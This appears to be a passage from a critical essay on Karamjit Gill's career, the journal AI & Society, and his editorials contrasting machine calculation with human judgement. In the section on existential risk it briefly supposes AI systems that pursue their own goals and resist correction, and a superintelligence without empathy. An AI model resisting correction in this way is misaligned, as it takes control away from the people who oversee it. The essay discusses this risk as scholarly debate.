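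In *Networking*, Singh and Dron gave a candid account of one part of the network, an attempt to have computing students in Delhi and Brighton build a website together about computer networks. The students were to post tutorials, discuss them in a forum and recommend useful web pages. Jon Dron had written software that let them choose their own criteria for rating a page, such as "good for beginners", and used those ratings to rank the recommendations.

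The online forum for students in Delhi and Brighton went badly. The Delhi term began in July and the Brighton term in October, so the first students to log on found nobody to talk to. Indian institutions typically had connections of 64 to 128 kilobits per second, slow even for the time. Delhi's mail server was down for several weeks, and a fault there destroyed the first set of recommendations. Students at both universities concentrated on work that earned marks, and few used the forum.

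After nearly two years, Singh and Dron wrote that they could not yet report significant success. They had fallen back on asking students in each country to write tutorials for the others to use, which involved hardly any collaboration. They also noticed that they had made most of their own progress when they met in person, partly because it was hard to pick up each other's meaning by email. Gill's theory that tacit knowledge depends on its social setting would have predicted this, but it was an awkward result for a network that was planning a virtual university.

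For a doctoral thesis at Brighton, *Collaborative academic projects in a cross-cultural context*, Rajapillai (2003) examined four projects in a large programme linking Europe and India, which may well have been this one. Rajapillai found that a project's success depended on whether it suited participants' personal goals, on the institutions and cultures around it, on its coordinators, and on how people communicated. The finding about personal goals fits the Delhi students well, since they ignored a forum that was ungraded.

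The network's other results were mostly publications, and there is no sign that the virtual university ever opened. *Cross-cultural model of collaboration* (Gill and Jain, 2002) is a 119-page synthesis report. Gill was also an editor of *Navigating Innovations*, a collection whose contributors compared regional development in India and Europe and concluded that no single model of innovation is best. A bookseller dates the collection to 2006, but the University of Brighton's record of one chapter, *Planning and developing cross-cultural collaboration in web-based ICT education*, shows that it first came out in New Delhi in 2003.

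### How the journal changed

Each network brought the journal new board members. Masuda and Satofuka came from the Japanese delegation, and Dietrich Brandt of Aachen, Ashok Jain and Partha Banerjee came from the work with India. The journal's subject matter also widened. In 2002 Gill published his account of the Indian network in the journal as *Knowledge networking in cross-cultural settings*. The 26-page paper covers development, local culture and the sharing of knowledge, with very little about AI.

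The journal's subtitle also changed. Gill's later editorials disagree about whether human-centred systems or machine intelligence came first, and his older references help to explain why. He cited the journal as the "Journal of human centred systems and machine intelligence" in the 1996 chapter and again in his paper on the Indian network in about 2000. The two phrases therefore shared a subtitle for at least part of the 1990s, and neither replaced the other.

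The combined form may date from the first issue, if someone added "machine intelligence" to Cooley's subtitle to specify what sort of systems the journal covered. This is a guess without a title page from 1987 to confirm it.

Gill dates the journal's present subtitle, "Journal of Knowledge, Culture and Communication", to the turn of the century and says that the network with India provided the framework for the journal's debate on those three subjects. His citation from about 2000 still has the old subtitle, so the change probably came shortly after that. The new subtitle put "knowledge" on the cover, as Gill had first wanted.

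## Editor and emeritus professor: Gill's writing on AI from the 2000s to 2026

Since the network with India ended, Gill has written about AI mostly in editorials for his own journal. In the longer ones he argues for a page or so and then summarises the papers in the issue one by one. The summaries are sympathetic, so readers can easily mistake a contributor's opinion for his.

### The emeritus title

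Gill signed his August 2016 editorial about Cooley as Professor Emeritus at Brighton, an honorary title for retired professors. This is the earliest known use, but no announcement from the university has been found, so he may have held the title for some time by then. No awarding body confirms a fellowship, a visiting post or another honour. Springer congratulated the journal's editors and reviewers as a group in a notice headed *Editorial Excellence*, based on a survey of authors' satisfaction.

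There is some evidence of Gill's personal influence. After Cooley died in 2020, Gill wrote an essay in his memory. *Strange affair of man with the machine*, an Athabasca University post about the essay, calls Gill "my friend, mentor and inspiration". The post was probably written by Jon Dron, who built the software for the students in Delhi and Brighton before moving to Athabasca.

### Judgement and calculation

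In *Transformative engagement*, Gill (2016) reworked some lines by T. S. Eliot to ask, "Where is the wisdom we have lost in algorithms?" In the next line he asked the same about judgement and calculation, and he has contrasted the two in nearly everything he has written about AI since.

He does not closely define calculation or judgement, but a loan application shows the difference. A program can calculate a score from the applicant's income and past debts. A loan officer who knows that the applicant's income fell because she spent a year nursing a parent might judge that the score misses something, and others can ask the officer to defend that judgement.

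Gill thinks the harm comes in stages. Organisations turn what people know into data and then treat the decision as a calculation on that data. The people who used to decide receive a result and have less and less reason to question it. In 2016 he credited Cooley with warning that this makes a person "an appendage of the machine". In *Actionable ethics* (Gill 2022), he applied the same idea to predictive algorithms. He borrowed the sociologist of science Helga Nowotny's image of people who trust the automatic pilot while flying blind in fog. He also took up her point that human responsibility weakens as people delegate more tasks.

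Gill treats two older arguments as one here, although they need different evidence. Weizenbaum made a moral argument about which decisions people should keep, and Cooley wrote about the loss of skill at work. A study of architects or radiologists could show that Cooley was wrong, but no such study could refute Weizenbaum's argument.

In 2022 Gill mainly criticised the "ethical machine", the hope that engineers could settle the disputes over bias and accountability by building ethics into AI systems. He traced this hope to a wish for solutions free of prejudice, a belief that calculation measures objectivity, and a confused idea that data are objective. He thought it also rested on the assumption that a machine's ethics can extend human ethics as earlier machines extended the body. He argued that human values are "diverse, social, cultural, and contextual" and do not fit the machine's logic,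 so he saw little point in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values.

This is a good argument against writing a single moral code into a machine. It is weaker against systems that learn from vast amounts of human writing, which contains many moral codes and plenty of context. Such a system can describe how a Catholic hospital and a secular one might see the same end-of-life decision, though people still have to decide which view should prevail.

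Gill's remedy is Rosenbrock's idea of designing machines with a purpose. In *Transformative engagement*, Gill presented the choice as "machines with purpose or machines for calculation". He presumably means that designers should start from what people need to do rather than from what is easiest to compute. Taken literally, the choice makes no sense, because a payroll program calculates and also has a purpose.

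### Transactions and relations

In the same editorial Gill distinguished transactional from relational interaction, again without defining the terms. A transaction seems to be an exchange that is complete in itself, such as booking a doctor's appointment, where it hardly matters who or what is at the other end. In a relational interaction, what passes between people depends on their history together and on tone, timing and gesture, as in a consultation with a doctor who has known the patient for ten years.

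Gill thought most interactive technology still handled transactions, while research was moving towards relations. Designers lacked a theory of the tacit side of people's relations with technology, a method for building it into an interface, and knowledge of how to make such an interface work in practice. He recommended Satinder Gill's 2015 book *Tacit Engagement* for the theory and the method. A member of the original Brighton group, she studies rhythm in speech, gesture and music. In her University of Cambridge profile, *Satinder Gill*, she asks why people lose the capacity "to judge with doubt" when they deal with an artificial representation of their own decision-making. Her question connects the two distinctions better than the editorial does. Someone talking to a colleague can hear hesitation and press the point, but a score on a screen gives no such cue.

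Some of Gill's examples of the shift are odd. He included crowdsourcing, which is highly transactional, since strangers often do small tasks for small payments. Chatbots have since made the distinction harder to apply. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has a history with its user and responds to tone, but it is doubtful that it has anything at stake.

### Existential risk and symbiosis

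*Transformative engagement* also contains Gill's plainest remarks on existential risk. He reported growing concern about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences" and cited a 2008–09 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on long-term futures. He wanted researchers to separate the myths from the real dangers and find ways to limit the harm autonomous systems might do. But he did not explain how people might lose control or how likely it was. Later in 2016, in the editorial about Cooley, he wrote that it was no surprise that socially minded researchers worried about superintelligence. He also suggested there that the values of the 1970s were returning in "socially useful artificial super intelligence", so he did not think the prospect wholly bad.

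Gill's argument about judgement suggests that people could lose control by accepting one calculation after another until nobody remembered how to decide without them. This could happen even without the kind of system many AI safety researchers worry about, one that pursues its own goals and resists correction.

*A Discourse on AI and Society*, which Gill co-wrote with O'Neill, Stapleton and others for a 2020 congress on automatic control, expressed far more alarm. They built the paper around a poem by Cooley, described an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, and compared a superintelligence without empathy to a psychopath. They also thought AI was developing too fast for research on "friendly AI" to keep up. Yet two years later, writing alone, Gill called the singularity, the supposed moment when machines overtake people, a mythical notion that it might be time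 to debunk.

The paper had four authors, so Gill may not have written the alarming pages. The passages he reused almost word for word in 2022 are a better guide to his own view. In them he asks whether people can shape technology for the common good, and objects to turning the future into a single story of singularity. He seems to be complaining that people tell this story as though the outcome were fixed, and so stop looking for choices. That criticism is fair, but the danger could still be real.

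Gill calls the better outcome symbiosis. Syracuse University lists his 2019 chapter "Designing AI futures: A symbiotic vision", and the paper from the following year probably shows what he had in mind. In it, he and his co-authors wanted to search many accounts of how AI and society affect each other for "possible symbiotic AI futures". This is much vaguer than the symbiosis in his 1996 book, which was between a skilled worker and a machine.

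### Ennals and commercial AI

In February 2025 the journal published an editorial in memory of Richard Ennals. It is headed *A tribute to Richard Ennals*, by the founding editorial team, but dblp's *AI & Society, Volume 40* (2025) lists Gill as its only author and its title as "The end AI innocence: genie is out of the bottle".

Most of the editorial's argument about commercial AI comes from Ennals, who had written in 2016 that AI had moved from exploration to exploitation, as ideas that once enthralled researchers became products for billions of people. He complained that financial institutions had let technologies they did not understand drive them, and he rejected ignorance as an excuse for the banking collapse. The editorial places the collapse in the 1980s, but the recession and austerity that he blamed on it fit 2008. He wanted people to regain control of their "technological destiny",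 which he thought required understanding the risks in each field where they used AI.

The closing paragraph is certainly Gill's, because in it he recalls organising the 1983 conference and meeting Ennals, but it doesn't mention commerce. The opening reference to ChatGPT is probably his too. In between, the text shifts from "he argued" to "we", and either man could have written some of the sentences, including a call to rescue AI from commercialism. Gill plainly sympathised with the complaint, but there is little sign that he added to it. The same editorial also summarises, without criticism, a paper advising executives on generative AI, whose authors point out that the steadiest profits of the California gold rush went to people who sold supplies to the miners.

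### What machines can do and who should decide

In his poem, Cooley challenges the machines with the question "will it pass the Sullenberger Hudson river test?" In January 2009 Captain Chesley Sullenberger lost both engines to a flock of geese soon after leaving New York. He decided that he could not reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River, and everyone on board survived. He showed fine judgement under pressure, and the airliner's flight-control software also protected it from stalling in the last seconds. The landing is therefore a better example of symbiosis between people and machines than of a contest between them.

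*Transformative engagement* opens with the motto "machines calculate, humans make judgements", which has aged badly as a statement about ability. By 2026 AI systems were diagnosing difficult simulated cases more accurately than physicians, even when the systems had to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Choosing the next question to ask a patient is the kind of skill that the human-centred tradition classed as tacit.

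Mathematics poses a difficulty for Gill because finding a proof takes more than calculation. A hard problem often needs an idea that nobody has had before. Cooley had held that imagination could not be reduced to rules, but by 2026 AI systems were proving conjectures that had defeated specialists for years.

He and later Gill were arguing against expert systems, which depended on somebody writing the rules. Later systems learn from examples, so a machine may acquire a skill that no specialist can put into words. Gill could reply that whatever a computer does is calculation by definition. But then no evidence could count against the motto, and it would not help a patient decide whose diagnosis to trust.

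These results do not affect Weizenbaum's argument. A correct diagnosis does not settle whether an elderly patient should have a risky operation, and someone has to take responsibility for the cases the system gets wrong. Anyone with the training, or another program, can check a proof, but a decision about treatment depends partly on what the patient wants.

The results do make the moral position harder to defend, because if a doctor who overrules the system is usually mistaken, keeping the decision in human hands will harm some patients. But a doctor who approves everything the system proposes exercises no judgement either, as Gill's own remarks on accepting calculations imply. Gill needs to explain when a person ought to defer to a machine, and the editorials do not. The medical system that Cooley described in 1987 suggests a start, because its designers wanted doctor and patient to discuss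 several treatments. With that arrangement, the machine could do most of the diagnosis and the patient would still have a choice.

### Guest's criticism of "human-centred AI"

Universities, companies and regulators have taken up the phrase "human-centred AI", usually without reference to Cooley or Gill. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, objects in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2026) that AI "cannot be any other way". She defines AI as any relationship in which a device appears to take over some human mental work, so even an abacus or an alarm clock can qualify. People are always part of that relationship, so calling some AI human-centred does not distinguish it from any other AI.

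Guest focuses on how a device affects the people involved. It may enhance their abilities, replace some work without much harm, or displace a skill and leave them worse off. The effect can vary from person to person. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Guest pointed out that a calculator does little harm to an adult who can already add, but can stop a child from learning how. She classed language models that write essays, image generators and companion chatbots as displacement, and argued that they also hide the work of badly paid people who prepare data and correct outputs.

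The preprint cites Weizenbaum, but neither Cooley nor Gill. Neither man seems to have answered Guest, so any reply from their tradition has to be inferred. One reply could be that "human-centred" was about who controls the work and whether their skill grows, which is close to Guest's own distinction between enhancement and displacement. Having people present was not enough, since Cooley objected to HARNESS even though the architects who used it were present all day. A follower of Cooley might add that Guest judges language models too quickly, because by her own reasoning about the calculator, it should matter whether the user is a schoolchild avoiding an essay or a scientist writing in a third language.

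Her point about hidden workers is harder to answer. Human-centred designers worked with the turner or the nurse who would use the system. Someone labelling data in another country is not a user, so they would not be included in that work.

Gill's journal has also published criticism of the phrase. Mark Ryan's "We're only human after all: a critique of human-centred AI" appeared there in March 2025. "Making sense of the human in human-centered AI", published that December, draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt and finds that prominent writers on human-centred AI treat the human as, among other things, an individual with a psychology, and neglect political life. This fairly describes much recent work but fits the Lucas Plan poorly, because the plan came from shop stewards in a dispute with their employer.

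### The journal in 2026

AI & Society now invites work on the cultural, social, ethical and philosophical sides of digital technology, and calls for a move from algorithms shaping society to "society shaping algorithms". It still describes itself as rooted in the human-centred tradition. Its four sections are research articles of about 10,000 words, an "Open Forum" for shorter work on social effects, reviews, and "Curmudgeon Corner", where authors complain about a trend in up to 1,500 words with no more than three references. The editors strongly discourage authors from using language models for anything beyond grammar and translation.

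The journal publishes a wide range of opinion, including papers on alignment, despite Gill's doubts about it. The 2025 volume includes Leonard Dung's "The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI" and Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini's "Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe".

The journal has also become very large. The February 2025 issue filled more than 900 pages, and by December the volume had passed page 5,780. TU Dresden's catalogue record for the journal gives a 2025 CiteScore of 10.9, which means that papers from the previous four years had drawn about eleven citations each in that period. It also gives a SNIP of 2.718, a measure that adjusts for how heavily researchers in each field cite one another, with about 1 as the norm. Some of the rise must come from the boom in AI, which has given people writing about its social effects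 more to cite. The same record lists the old subtitle, "the journal of human-centred systems and machine intelligence", with a starting date of 1987, which is some evidence that both phrases were there from the beginning.

It is less clear who edits *AI & Society* in late 2026. A version of the journal's Springer page with figures for 2023 listed Karamjit Gill as the only editor. The Queensland University of Technology reported in *Announcement*, an undated notice from 2023 or later, that Marcus Foth had become an associate editor. He was to work with Karamjit and Satinder Gill, and with Xin Wei Sha on Curmudgeon Corner. The University of Cambridge calls Satinder Gill the managing editor in its profile.

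In December 2025, six other people published *The machine in the manuscript* (Shin, Suchanová and colleagues, 2025), a piece about the journal's editorial problems. At least four of them, Donghee Shin, Jeffrey Benjamin White, Liam Magee and Manh-Tung Ho, had written for the journal before. The subtitle, "editorial dilemmas", suggests that they had taken on editorial work, but the bibliographic record does not list their roles. Gill had not necessarily stepped down, since a journal of this size needs many editors. There is no announcement of a successor, and no dated statement from late 2026 that he is still in charge.
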